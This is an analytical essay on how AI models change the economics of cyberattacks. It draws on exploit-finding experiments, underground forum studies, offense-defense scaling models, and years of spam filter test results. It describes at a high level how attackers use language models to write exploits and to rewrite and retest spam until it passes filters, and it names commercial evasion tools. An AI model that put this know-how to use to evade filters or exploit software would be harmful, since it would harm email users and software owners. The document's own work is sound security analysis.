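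Smart contracts are close to the best target for an automated attacker. Their code is public, the agent can tell that it has succeeded because its balance goes up, and the exploit itself delivers the money. They also attract rivals. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning stranger rescued the money in the other contract.

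Ordinary software has also become cheaper to attack. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* that a researcher at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. Finding it took an hour, building an exploit took two more, and the tokens cost less than $200. At $5 per user, a $200 exploit would need 40 users to break even instead of 10,000. The true cost is higher, since the $200 leaves out the expert's pay and any failed searches. But expertise may matter less than it did. Otto (2026) describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models and six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use.

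The Java flaw counts against one part of the original argument. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, which was one reason to expect attackers to turn to rarely used programs. A year later, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 898 known and since-repaired flaws in widely used software. With some protections switched off, it built working exploits for 157 of them, each within two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in February 2026, built 15. If an exploit costs a few hundred dollars for either kind of program, the one with more users is the better target under the formula.

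Rarely used software may still be the easier target, because nobody is repairing it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). A developer who does not answer email about a serious flaw in an extension with 800 users is unlikely to make a similar effort.

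### From tests to crimes

All of these experiments measure what a model can do when researchers ask it to attack something, not what criminals do.

The most thorough evidence on criminals' behaviour counts against this case. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and read 3,202 threads closely to see how criminals had taken up AI. They found no credible accounts of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability, no sign of new markets or targets, and almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the business side of cybercrime, such as managing botnets or collecting the money. People who could already program said models saved them time. Beginners got little from them, partly because they could already get ready-made tools, and programming had not been what held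 them back.

Criminals had adopted AI mainly in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as filling websites with text to attract advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. Many of these schemes earned little, and some people used models to produce more because each item was earning less. Some fraudsters discussed giving fewer victims more personal attention for higher returns, which was a hint of the move towards depth that Carlini and colleagues predicted, but people still did much of that work themselves.

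Hughes and colleagues accept that criminals who profit from AI may keep quiet about it, and that established groups may differ from the forums they studied. But they argue that these forums depend on selling tools and services, so anyone with a method that worked would gain customers and status by advertising it. People did talk openly about AI where it helped, as with the advertising websites. The forums are good evidence that models had not transformed everyday cybercrime by the end of 2025, the date of the latest posts quoted, but much weaker evidence about professional groups or the models that arrived in 2026.

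The first confirmed counterexample came in May 2026, when Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group had found a way around the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in its implementation probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a fix. By November, Google was describing criminals' growing use of AI across their operations, as Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*.

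The May case supports the claim about costs more than the claim about targets. The group used AI to do something that used to require rare skill, but it still chose a popular program and planned to attack as many users as possible, as criminals had always done. One case can't show what most groups will choose, but this one fits the formula, in which cheaper exploits make small targets worth attacking without making large ones less attractive.

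Evidence is thinnest on how profitable tailored extortion is. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) predicts that automation will make smaller victims worth attacking, and Carlini wrote in November 2025 that recent malware had begun to search victims' files for blackmail material. Neither measured how many people pay, or how much, when a stranger threatens to expose an affair. If each secret costs a blackmailer $200 and one victim in ten pays, the blackmailer has to collect $2,000 from each one who pays to break even, and has to receive the money without getting caught.

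## The case that a new balance forms and others pay for it

If tailored attacks become profitable, defenders will respond, and they can buy the same cheap models. On the third view, this returns miss rates to roughly their old range, but only after a delay, and much of the cost falls on users, small organisations and whoever the attackers target next.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes how a new balance forms. More attacks lead victims to tighten their security and software makers to fix more flaws, which makes later attacks harder. One expert the institute consulted had seen this on a small scale with ransomware. When a cheap new exploit appears, every gang uses it at once, and the spike is over within a couple of weeks. But it ends partly because the gangs have run out of vulnerable victims they haven't already attacked.

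### Why attackers may gain first

Analysts often describe the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. For example, an attacker might need to spend $3 for every $1 the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change as both sides spend more.

One of their examples is the search for software flaws. A program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender look for them independently. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so:

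**usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

- *A* is the attacker's effort, and min(*N*, *A*) is the number of flaws the attacker finds.
- *D* is the defender's effort, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Usable flaws |
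|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaw, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that more and more of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker gets nothing, however hard it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

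In the model, a better search tool counts as extra effort on both sides. If the tool makes everyone five times as productive, the example moves from the first row to the third and the attacker's gain nearly triples. If it makes everyone ten times as productive, the attacker gains nothing.

The early gain may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favour the defender. This overlap seems likely if both sides use similar language models.

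### When the defenders' gain never comes

Three conditions produce the defenders' later gain. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop attacks there, the defender must be able to cover every point, and an attacker who fails at every point must fail overall. (A fourth condition, that thin coverage leaves gaps, explains the attacker's early gain.) The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a missing one removes the guarantee without proving that attackers win. The conditions and the simplifications in the model suggest four ways for the gain not to arrive:

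- The defender can't cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor may miss, so if both sides fire ten times as many, about ten times as many missiles hit the ship. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.
- New flaws appear as fast as the defender finds old ones. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest.
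- Finding a flaw does not fix it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported thousands of serious flaws found with Anthropic's model, but software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by early April.
- The defender does not increase its effort. If the defender stays at one unit while the attacker goes to ten, nine of the ten flaws are usable.

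Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work, but spam and phishing look more like the missiles than the software flaws. A filter has no fixed list of bad messages to finish blocking. If its catch rate stays at 99.9% and attackers send ten times as much, ten times as much gets through. Filters do have an advantage over missile defenses, because they don't use up an interceptor on each message and can apply what they learn from one message to millions of others. Still, a new balance in email would have to come from a higher catch rate, which the scaling argument does not guarantee.

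### What a delay costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the timing matters. Suppose criminals spend $50,000 a month on a million attacks at five cents each. Defences miss 1% of them, so 10,000 get through. One in a hundred of those succeeds and costs the victim $1,000, so victims lose a total of $100,000 a month.

Automation then cuts the cost of an attempt to half a cent. The same budget buys ten million attempts, and losses rise to $1 million a month. After a delay, defenders reduce the miss rate to 0.1%, and losses return to $100,000 a month. Each month of delay adds $900,000 in losses, equal to nine ordinary months.

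| Delay | Miss rate afterwards | Extra losses after five years | Extra losses after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.1% | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| 6 months | 0.2% | $10.8 million | $16.8 million |
| 24 months | 0.1% | $21.6 million | $21.6 million |
| 24 months | 0.2% | $25.2 million | $31.2 million |

For 14 years, a quick response that leaves losses permanently doubled keeps total losses lower than a full recovery that takes two years. So the length of the transition can matter more than the level at which losses settle. If the miss rate fell steadily during the delay instead of all at once, the delay would add half as much to losses, but the quick response would still keep the total lower for years.

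The example assumes the criminals' budget stays fixed, which is probably too optimistic. If they keep everything the victims lose, $50,000 of attacks brings in $1 million a month during the delay, and profits that large attract competitors. On the other hand, attackers may run out of easy victims. Even after a full recovery, defenders must check ten million attempts a month instead of one million.

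*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a model of layered defences, in which the chance of a breach is especially sensitive to how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly attackers get past each layer. If defenders become slightly slower relative to attackers, this can do as much harm as an enormous increase in the number of attacks.

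### How long it might last

Several researchers and institutes expect attackers to have a temporary advantage, for broadly similar reasons. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, says AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people. Defenders find it harder to speed up checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing fixes, because a mistake can break systems that people depend on. In the long run, defenders could benefit from their ability to monitor their own systems continuously, but only with investment and coordination. The report also compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them. Better software practices, regulation and cyber insurance came after major incidents.

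BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* makes the narrower point that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic, working with Mozilla, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and developers still had to check each one, write a fix and get it to users. Mozilla can do that, but many small open-source projects can't, so the number of known but unrepaired flaws is likely to grow.

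Anthropic's Carlini and colleagues expect a "new equilibrium" that favours defenders, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a tool that feeds a program vast numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they later became a standard part of defence. The precedent is reasonable, though fuzzers, unlike language models, can't write phishing emails or negotiate ransoms. Anthropic also sells language models, so it has an interest in the conclusion that powerful models will make everyone safer.

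Estimates of how long the transition will last differ widely. In *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months* (Alspach, 2026), Galina Antova, who runs a company selling automated defence, says defenders could gain that advantage in 12 to 18 months. Alexander Gostev of the security company Kaspersky writes of a "transitional decade". At $900,000 a month, 18 months would cost about $16 million and ten years would cost $108 million.

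There may also be more than one transition. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. At that pace, a defender who takes two years to adapt falls six doublings behind. The Golden Gate Institute warns that rapid change generally helps attackers until conditions stabilize, and that conditions may not stabilize.

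So far, there is little sign of the expected surge in attacks. In September 2026, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may be slow to adopt the tools, or the patches may be arriving in time. The second explanation would support the view that the old balance never broke.

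### Who pays in the meantime

Defenders can win back some time by slowing everything down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* mentions requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers and locking accounts. These measures make honest customers wait too, just as CAPTCHAs made them solve puzzles. Tighter rules for sending mail put a similar burden on small organisations that run their own servers.

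Small organisations may also take a larger share of the attacks. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite data from the research firm Cyentia showing that companies with over $1 billion in revenue have become a third less likely to suffer an incident since 2008, while small businesses have become twice as likely. Most of that change happened before language models were useful to criminals, so AI did not cause it, but it shows that large companies can become safer while small ones become less safe. In the same data, the typical firm became 3.7 times as likely to have an incident. This suggests the old balance was much less stable for businesses than for consumers, although better reporting may explain part of the increase.

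Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why many organisations are so exposed. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such weak security was not necessarily foolish while skilled attackers were too scarce to target most companies, but automation removes that protection. Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to delay spending more on security until attackers have done substantial damage.

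The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion, while victims paid about $250,000 in ransom. That is $16,000 of damage for every dollar the attackers received, compared with about $100 for spam.

### A level and a date

A serious objection is that a new balance always forms if any level of loss counts as one. If losses double and then stop growing, someone can call the doubled level an equilibrium, and if they keep growing, someone can say the transition isn't over. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the related problem of shifting baselines, where people overlook a huge change because it arrives in small steps. Even Antova's prediction would be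 difficult to score, because it gives a date but no level of loss.

The prediction also needs a specific measure, because people use "offense-defense balance" to mean spending, damage, difficulty and several other things, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out. Miss rates and false positives from repeated tests would show whether filters had recovered. Incident rates and losses relative to revenue, broken down by company size, would show which companies had been harmed most. Surveys of the time people lose to checks and locked accounts would measure the burden on users.

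Healey and Jain report that attackers took 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and only five in 2023. They count this as encouraging, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry. But the change is bad for businesses that take more than two weeks to install updates.

One way to test the third view might be to predict that miss rates will rise above their 2026 range, but that well-run mail filters will again miss less than 0.7% of spam by the end of 2028, while small businesses will suffer more incidents than in 2025. If miss rates never rise, the old balance has held. If they rise and stay high past the end of 2028, the prediction has failed and the case for a break is much stronger. If filters recover but small businesses suffer more incidents, the third view looks right, provided that automation caused the increase.

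The three views part on seven questions:

1. Can an attacker that rewrites and retests messages raise the miss rate of a good spam filter for longer than the filter takes to adapt?
2. Does endless variation in malicious code still matter when security software watches what the code does?
3. Once machines could solve CAPTCHAs, did websites keep bots out, and what did it cost their visitors?
4. Is tailored fraud now cheap enough to make money from ordinary people?
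5. How much changes when software can carry out an entire intrusion without a human operator?
6. Does the difficulty of collecting and keeping the money still limit how many attacks are worth making?
7. Can defenders, including small ones, cut their own costs as quickly as attackers cut theirs?

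## Can an attacker that rewrites and retests get past spam filters?

Spammers used software to reword their messages long before language models existed. A language model rewords better, and it can also send each version to a test mailbox, check whether it reached the inbox, and write another if it didn't. Whether this defeats a good filter depends on how much the filter relies on wording and how long a successful version keeps working.

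### What a filter looks at

Most of the evidence a mail filter uses comes from outside the text. The filter looks up the sending machine on blocklists and in its own records of earlier mail. It then authenticates the sender using SPF, DKIM and DMARC. SPF is a domain's public list of the servers that may send its mail, DKIM is a digital signature on the message, and DMARC is the domain's policy for what the receiver should do when neither matches the sender address the reader sees.

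The filter also compares the domains in the message's links with lists of domains that spammers have advertised. Grooten describes a 2010 product that also checked each link's name servers, the machines that direct browsers to a domain. A spammer's new domain could then look suspicious because it shared name servers with known spam domains. Finally, the filter scores the text, and users' spam reports change how it treats later messages.

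The checks that ignore wording catch most spam on their own. In the 2010 test, Spamhaus Project blocklists, which looked only at machines and domains, caught 97.14% of spam and blocked no legitimate mail. In December 2022, Răileanu and Luca tested similar lists from the company Abusix, which caught 99.02%. That figure overstates the lists' performance, because Abusix had also supplied 92% of the spam. On spam from Project Honey Pot, the lists caught 95.16%.

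A spammer who rewrites the text still sends from the same machines and links to the same website, so all these checks give the same results as before. But the spammer's earnings depend on the share of spam that gets through, and rewriting can increase that share greatly. Suppose the sender and link checks stop 95% of spam and the text score stops 98% of the rest. One message in 1,000 gets through. If rewriting defeated the text score completely, one in 20 would get through, fifty times as many.

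### Scoring the words

The programmer Paul Graham popularised the classic way to score text in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*. The filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, and combines the counts using Bayes' rule. Here is a small example with invented numbers:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
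| pills | 20% | 0.2% | 100 |
| click | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| treatment | 2% | 1% | 2 |

If a message is as likely to be spam as not before the filter reads it, and words occur independently, multiplying the ratios gives the odds that the message is spam. With "pills" and "click", the odds are 300 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. Graham's filter, which used the fifteen most informative words in each message, blocked anything above 90%. If the spammer replaces "pills" with "treatment", the odds drop to 6 to 1, or 86%, and the message gets through.

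The new version won't get through for long. Suppose the filter learned from 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, about as many as Graham used, and users now report 1,000 copies of the new version. "Treatment" then occurs in about 22% of the filter's spam, and the new version scores 99%. An email from a clinic that asks patients to click to confirm their treatment would get the same score. A real filter could also use other words and the clinic's good record as a sender, but the more closely spam resembles ordinary business mail, the more each round of learning risks false positives.

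*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this back-and-forth as a game in which each change to a message causes the spammer some loss, for instance because an odd synonym puts buyers off. The spammer makes the set of changes that gets the message through with the least loss, as long as delivery is worth more than that loss. A filter based on this model treats an innocent-looking message as suspect if a few low-loss changes would have turned typical spam into it. In the paper's spam experiments, this filter did far better than an ordinary one against the same spammer. Language models probably weaken this defence, because they can make almost any change with little loss, even replacing a whole paragraph without making it read oddly.

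The game assumes that each side knows exactly how the other works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered an attacker who sees only whether each test message gets through. For a filter that adds up word scores, they proved that the number of tests the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of words, although the number of possible messages grows exponentially. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they found that a spammer could get half of all blocked spam past two kinds of filter by adding 150 or fewer innocent words without testing, or 30 with testing.

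Both filters looked only at words, and neither learned during the attack. Later experiments with language models share some of this weakness. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) compared how well Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint caught phishing emails before and after a model reworded them, and all three did worse on the reworded ones. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to three big webmail services. Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also marked 58 to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam, so it did not tell the two apart very well.

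The experiment mostly tested the text score and how the services treat unfamiliar senders, so its results are less alarming than they look next to miss rates of a fraction of a percent. Sending 63 messages hardly gives a machine a bad record, and no large group of users receives and reports them. A criminal who wants to make money has to send many more messages, which gives the other checks a sending record and user reports to use.

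### What a working version costs

The value of the loop comes from reusing a version that has passed. Adding the cost of finding one to the cost of sending gives:

**cost per delivered message = w / (q × L) + s**

- *w* is the cost of writing and testing one version.
- *q* is the share of versions that pass.
- *L* is the number of messages the attacker gets delivered before the filter learns to block that version.
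- *s* is the cost of sending one message.

Suppose each version costs one cent and one in 1,000 passes the filter. A passing version then costs $10. If it reaches 10,000 inboxes before the filter learns to block it, rewriting and retesting adds $1,000 per million messages, more than twelve times the old sending price of $80 per million.

However, the $80 pays only to send a million messages. Getting a million into inboxes without testing would cost $80,000 if the filter catches 99.9% of spam, or $4,000 if it catches 98%, both much more than $1,000.

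| Inboxes reached before the filter learns | Cost per million delivered, including sending |
|---|---|
| 100 | $100,080 |
| 1,000 | $10,080 |
| 10,000 | $1,080 |
| 100,000 | $180 |

Against the 99.9% filter, rewriting and retesting breaks even with blind sending when a version reaches about 125 inboxes. Testing wastes money if a version reaches fewer than that, and the filter has lost most of its effect if a version reaches far more. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how quickly the defender learns.

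The formula favors the attacker by assuming that a version that passes in the test mailbox will pass everywhere until the filter learns the text. In practice, the sending machines also end up on blocklists, as most of the Storm botnet's did, and a version that gets past Gmail may fail at Microsoft. The 999 failed tests also give the filter samples of the campaign that it can learn from before the real sending starts.

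The one-cent price, however, may be too high. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, paid about three cents per email, which included searching the web for information about each recipient. Plain rewording needs no such research. If it costs a tenth of a cent, the loop's contribution to every figure in the table falls by a factor of ten, and the defender has to learn ten times as fast to compensate.

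Retesting is more expensive per delivered message when emails are personalised, because an email about one person's job can't be reused for anyone else, so *L* is one. At three cents a version and one pass in 1,000, each delivered message would cost $30. If one in ten tailored messages passes, which is more plausible for mail that resembles ordinary correspondence, the cost is 30 cents.

There is little evidence on how fast filters learn. In Răileanu and Luca's December 2025 test, a phishing campaign aimed at Office 365 users got past most of the products, even though its forged sender address failed the SPF check. The campaign ran from 15:12 to 17:33. To reach 10,000 inboxes in that time, a spammer would need to deliver only 71 messages a minute, which is very little for a botnet. But we don't know how many inboxes this campaign reached, or whether it stopped because the filters had caught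 up or because the sender had finished.

Filters can also make up for slow learning by removing messages that have already arrived. Microsoft counts these removals separately when it compares mail filters. A message removed before anyone opens it earns the attacker nothing, so the useful *L* is smaller than the number of messages delivered.

### Tools for sale

Criminals can already buy software that offers parts of this loop. In 2025 the security company Varonis described SpamGPT, a $5,000 package that writes messages, sends them and monitors whether they reach the inbox. Later that year Abnormal AI, which sells email protection, described InboxPrime AI, a $1,000 tool that writes campaigns and checks drafts for features likely to trigger a filter. TheMailer, on sale for $6,000 in November 2026, comes closest to the full loop because it reportedly rewrites blocked messages until they reach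 the inbox.

All these accounts come from security vendors, who sell products against the threat and rely heavily on what the tools' sellers promise. An asking price shows what a seller hopes to get, but not the pass rate or how long a version lasts, and the attacker's profit depends on both. The prices are no great obstacle. At the 2008 rate, $6,000 would have paid for sending 75 million messages, a small campaign by Storm's standards.

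### Half of all spam

There is much better evidence that spammers use language models. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many of the hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by the email security company Barracuda between February 2022 and April 2025 were machine-written. The researchers worked at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

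Nobody can tell for certain from the text alone whether a machine wrote an email. People must have written almost all spam sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the researchers ran three detectors of machine-written text on this earlier mail. Anything a detector flagged there was almost certainly a mistake, which let them measure how often each one raised false alarms. They also ran the detectors on emails they had generated themselves to measure how much machine-written text each one missed.

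All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written email after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one estimated that machines had written at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025. These are minimums because a detector tuned to avoid false alarms misses some machine-written mail. The 51% figure is more than a year and a half old, and the true share has probably risen since, as it did throughout the study.

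The models seem to have changed how spam is written more than the schemes behind it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded variants of the same message. Barracuda took this as a sign that attackers were testing which wording got past defences and drew more clicks, much as advertisers do. The variants are consistent with rewriting and retesting, but ordinary templates also produce variants, and the emails alone aren't enough to tell whether anyone looked at the results.

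The sample consists of emails that Barracuda detected, so it can't show how many machine-written ones got through. If models made spam much harder to catch, the machine-written share of spam would be higher in people's inboxes than in the study. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, as saying that there were still effective ways to counter such emails as long as they remained text-based.

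To find out whether he was right, we need the miss rate.

### Sixteen years of filter tests

Virus Bulletin has regularly tested mail filters on live spam since 2009. Its December 2022 report is a good baseline because the test ended on 21 November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The table shows how many of every 10,000 spam messages each of three filters missed.

| Report | Bitdefender | FortiMail | Rspamd (open source) |
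|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 186 | 160 | not in the test |
| September 2021 | 6 | 20 | 292 |
| December 2022 | 1.5 | 3 | 237 |
| December 2025 | 0.8 | 8 | 2,084 |
| June 2026 | 1.8 | 5 | 3,199 |

Bitdefender's spam catch rate rose from 98.14% in January 2010 to 99.98% in December 2022. Virus Bulletin (2026) reported a rate of 99.979% in March 2026, and Răileanu and Luca reported 99.994% in September. Since late 2025, the filter has missed between about 0.6 and 2.1 of every 10,000 spam emails. Its miss rate stayed about the same while machines came to write at least half of all spam.

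Phishing is a harder test, and filters have a more mixed record on it. Bitdefender missed one phishing email out of 4,881 in the December 2022 report, none out of 12,884 in December 2025 and seven out of 11,004 in June 2026. Its catch rate was 99.98% in December 2022 and 99.970% in September 2026, a difference of about one message in 10,000. FortiMail, SEPPmail, Zoho Mail and the two filters from N-able all caught a larger share of phishing in June 2026 than in December 2022. N-able's miss rate fell from 0.94% to 0.05%.

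Several products did slightly worse on phishing in June 2026 than six months before. That could be an early sign of trouble, but filters have had worse declines. *Latest spam filter test sees significant drop in catch rates* (Grooten, 2015) reported that the average miss rate had risen from 0.18% to 0.4% in about three months. Grooten warned against reading too much into the rise because spam is volatile, and the later results of commercial products supported his caution. A similar rise today would not prove that language models had broken spam filters.

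Rewriting and retesting has not produced a lasting rise in the share of bulk spam that well-run commercial filters miss. Either the filters learn too quickly for this to be worthwhile, or few spammers do it properly. The first explanation would be much more reassuring, but we can't tell from the tests which is right.

The messages that got past filters in 2026 suggest that wording was rarely what let them through. The September report's examples include a German payment reminder and a Romanian bank notice, which both came from domains that passed the authentication checks and hid where their links led. The linked page in the German case checked the visitor's browser and time zone before redirecting anyone, so an automated scanner would probably have seen nothing wrong. A third example, in Dutch, crudely warned recipients that their device had "631 dangerous viruses". Phishing emails that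 many filters missed in late 2022 had also hidden their links, using the link-shortening services of Twitter and LinkedIn.

### The filter that got worse

Rspamd is the exception, missing 2.4% of spam in December 2022, 21% in December 2025 and 32% in June 2026. Its catch rate for phishing fell from 91% to 55%. It also blocked 3.3% of legitimate mail in the June test, up from 0.9%, so it hadn't simply become more lenient.

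Between 2022 and 2026, Rspamd's catch rate fell from 98% to 63% on spam from Abusix and from 97% to 71% on spam from Project Honey Pot. Abusix supplied most of the spam in 2022 and Project Honey Pot most of it in 2026, but that change probably doesn't explain the overall drop, since the rate fell sharply for both sources. Spam itself seems to have become harder for this filter to catch, at least as Virus Bulletin had set it up.

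One possible reason, based on the theory, is that anyone can download an open-source filter and test messages against a private copy as often as they like, without the defender seeing the failures. That is close to the attacker in Lowd and Meek's proof. Another possibility is that more spam now comes through reputable services, and a filter can't assess it without a commercial company's data on senders and links. Răileanu and Luca blame abuse of trusted infrastructure for the weaker products' difficulties in June. The paid version of Rspamd did better, though its catch rate had also fallen, from 98.8% to 93% in six months.

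None of this proves that language models are responsible. It fits the view that a new balance forms but leaves other people worse off, because the organisations most likely to rely on a free filter are those that can't afford a commercial one.

### What gets past Microsoft 365

Many organisations use the mail filter included in Microsoft 365. In May 2026 Virus Bulletin began testing products that add a second filter, and the results also show how much Microsoft's basic filter misses. In the first *VB ESA* report (2026), the basic filter missed 108 of 25,610 spam messages, none of 3,704 phishing messages and 6 of 234 messages with malware attached. It also blocked 5 of 376 legitimate messages. In August, Virus Bulletin found that it missed 131 of 93,734 spam messages, 4 of 9,725 phishing messages and 21 of 1,013 messages with malware.

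The spam miss rate fell from 0.42% in May to 0.14% in August, while the malware miss rate fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. Of the 108 spam messages missed in May, 46 were in Spanish and 37 were in English. If filters are weaker in languages other than English, that would help attackers, since a model can write in any of them for the same price. But the report doesn't give the languages of the spam that Microsoft caught, so we can't tell whether its filter missed Spanish spam at a higher rate. One of the two add-on filters stopped 99 of the 108 missed messages, and the other stopped 107.

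Virus Bulletin cautions against using these numbers to judge Microsoft 365, because they reflect one configuration without Microsoft's more advanced protection. They are still useful as a rough check on the main series, where companies choose whether to publish their results. About half of the products in the 2026 tests took part privately, and a company that expects a bad result has good reason to do so. Microsoft's filter was included only as a baseline, and its miss rate was still well under 1%.

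The August test also came just before a surge in phishing. Microsoft counted 41% more phishing emails in September than in August, according to THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026), and Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes the rise as sharp. The count doesn't show how many of those emails reached an inbox.

### Mail that traps don't receive

Virus Bulletin has also changed its spam sources, its scoring and how it feeds messages to the products since 2010, so the fall from 186 misses to one or two is only a rough measure of progress. The comparison between 2022 and 2026 is more reliable, but the share of spam from each source still changed a great deal between those years.

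The most serious gap in these tests is the kind of mail they use. Much of the spam comes from traps, which are addresses that belong to nobody and exist only to attract spammers. An attacker who researches each victim has no reason to write to such an address. The tests might also fail to show that a message tuned against Gmail's filter alone can get past it, because the products tested might all block that message.

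Microsoft's comparisons use its customers' real mail, including any targeted attacks they receive. Microsoft (2026) found that between February and April 2026, add-on filters improved the catch of malicious messages by an average of 0.13%, down from 0.24% in the previous report. If much targeted mail were getting past Microsoft's filter, a second filter would probably catch more of it. However, Microsoft has an obvious interest in this result, which also leaves out messages that get past both filters.

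Proofpoint, another filter company, is more worried. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presents its argument that AI-written phishing and business email compromise evade the familiar signals. Proofpoint offers its own detection method as a remedy, but that commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. A request to change a supplier's bank details needs no link or attachment, and if it comes from the supplier's own hijacked account, it passes every check on the sender. The filter then has only the text to judge, and because the attacker sends only one copy, it has no others to learn from.

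## Does endless variation defeat malware detection?

An attacker can give every victim a different file, which puts antivirus software in the same position as a mail filter that sees only one copy of a message. Software can produce as many versions as the attacker wants, and a proof from the 1980s implies that no detector can recognise all of them without error.

### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus. A virus here means a program that changes other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

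The proof starts by assuming that a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector classes it as a virus, the program does nothing, so it isn't one. If the detector classes it as harmless, the program infects other files. The detector is wrong either way, so it isn't perfect.

By a similar argument, no program can always tell whether two files are versions of the same virus. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur reviewed several more results of this kind. For example, no program can detect every file that unpacks hidden code while running, or every file that waits for a trigger before doing harm.

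Watching a program's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, technically acts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether this is harmful depends on the source code, so detecting viruses perfectly by their behaviour would require detecting malicious code perfectly.

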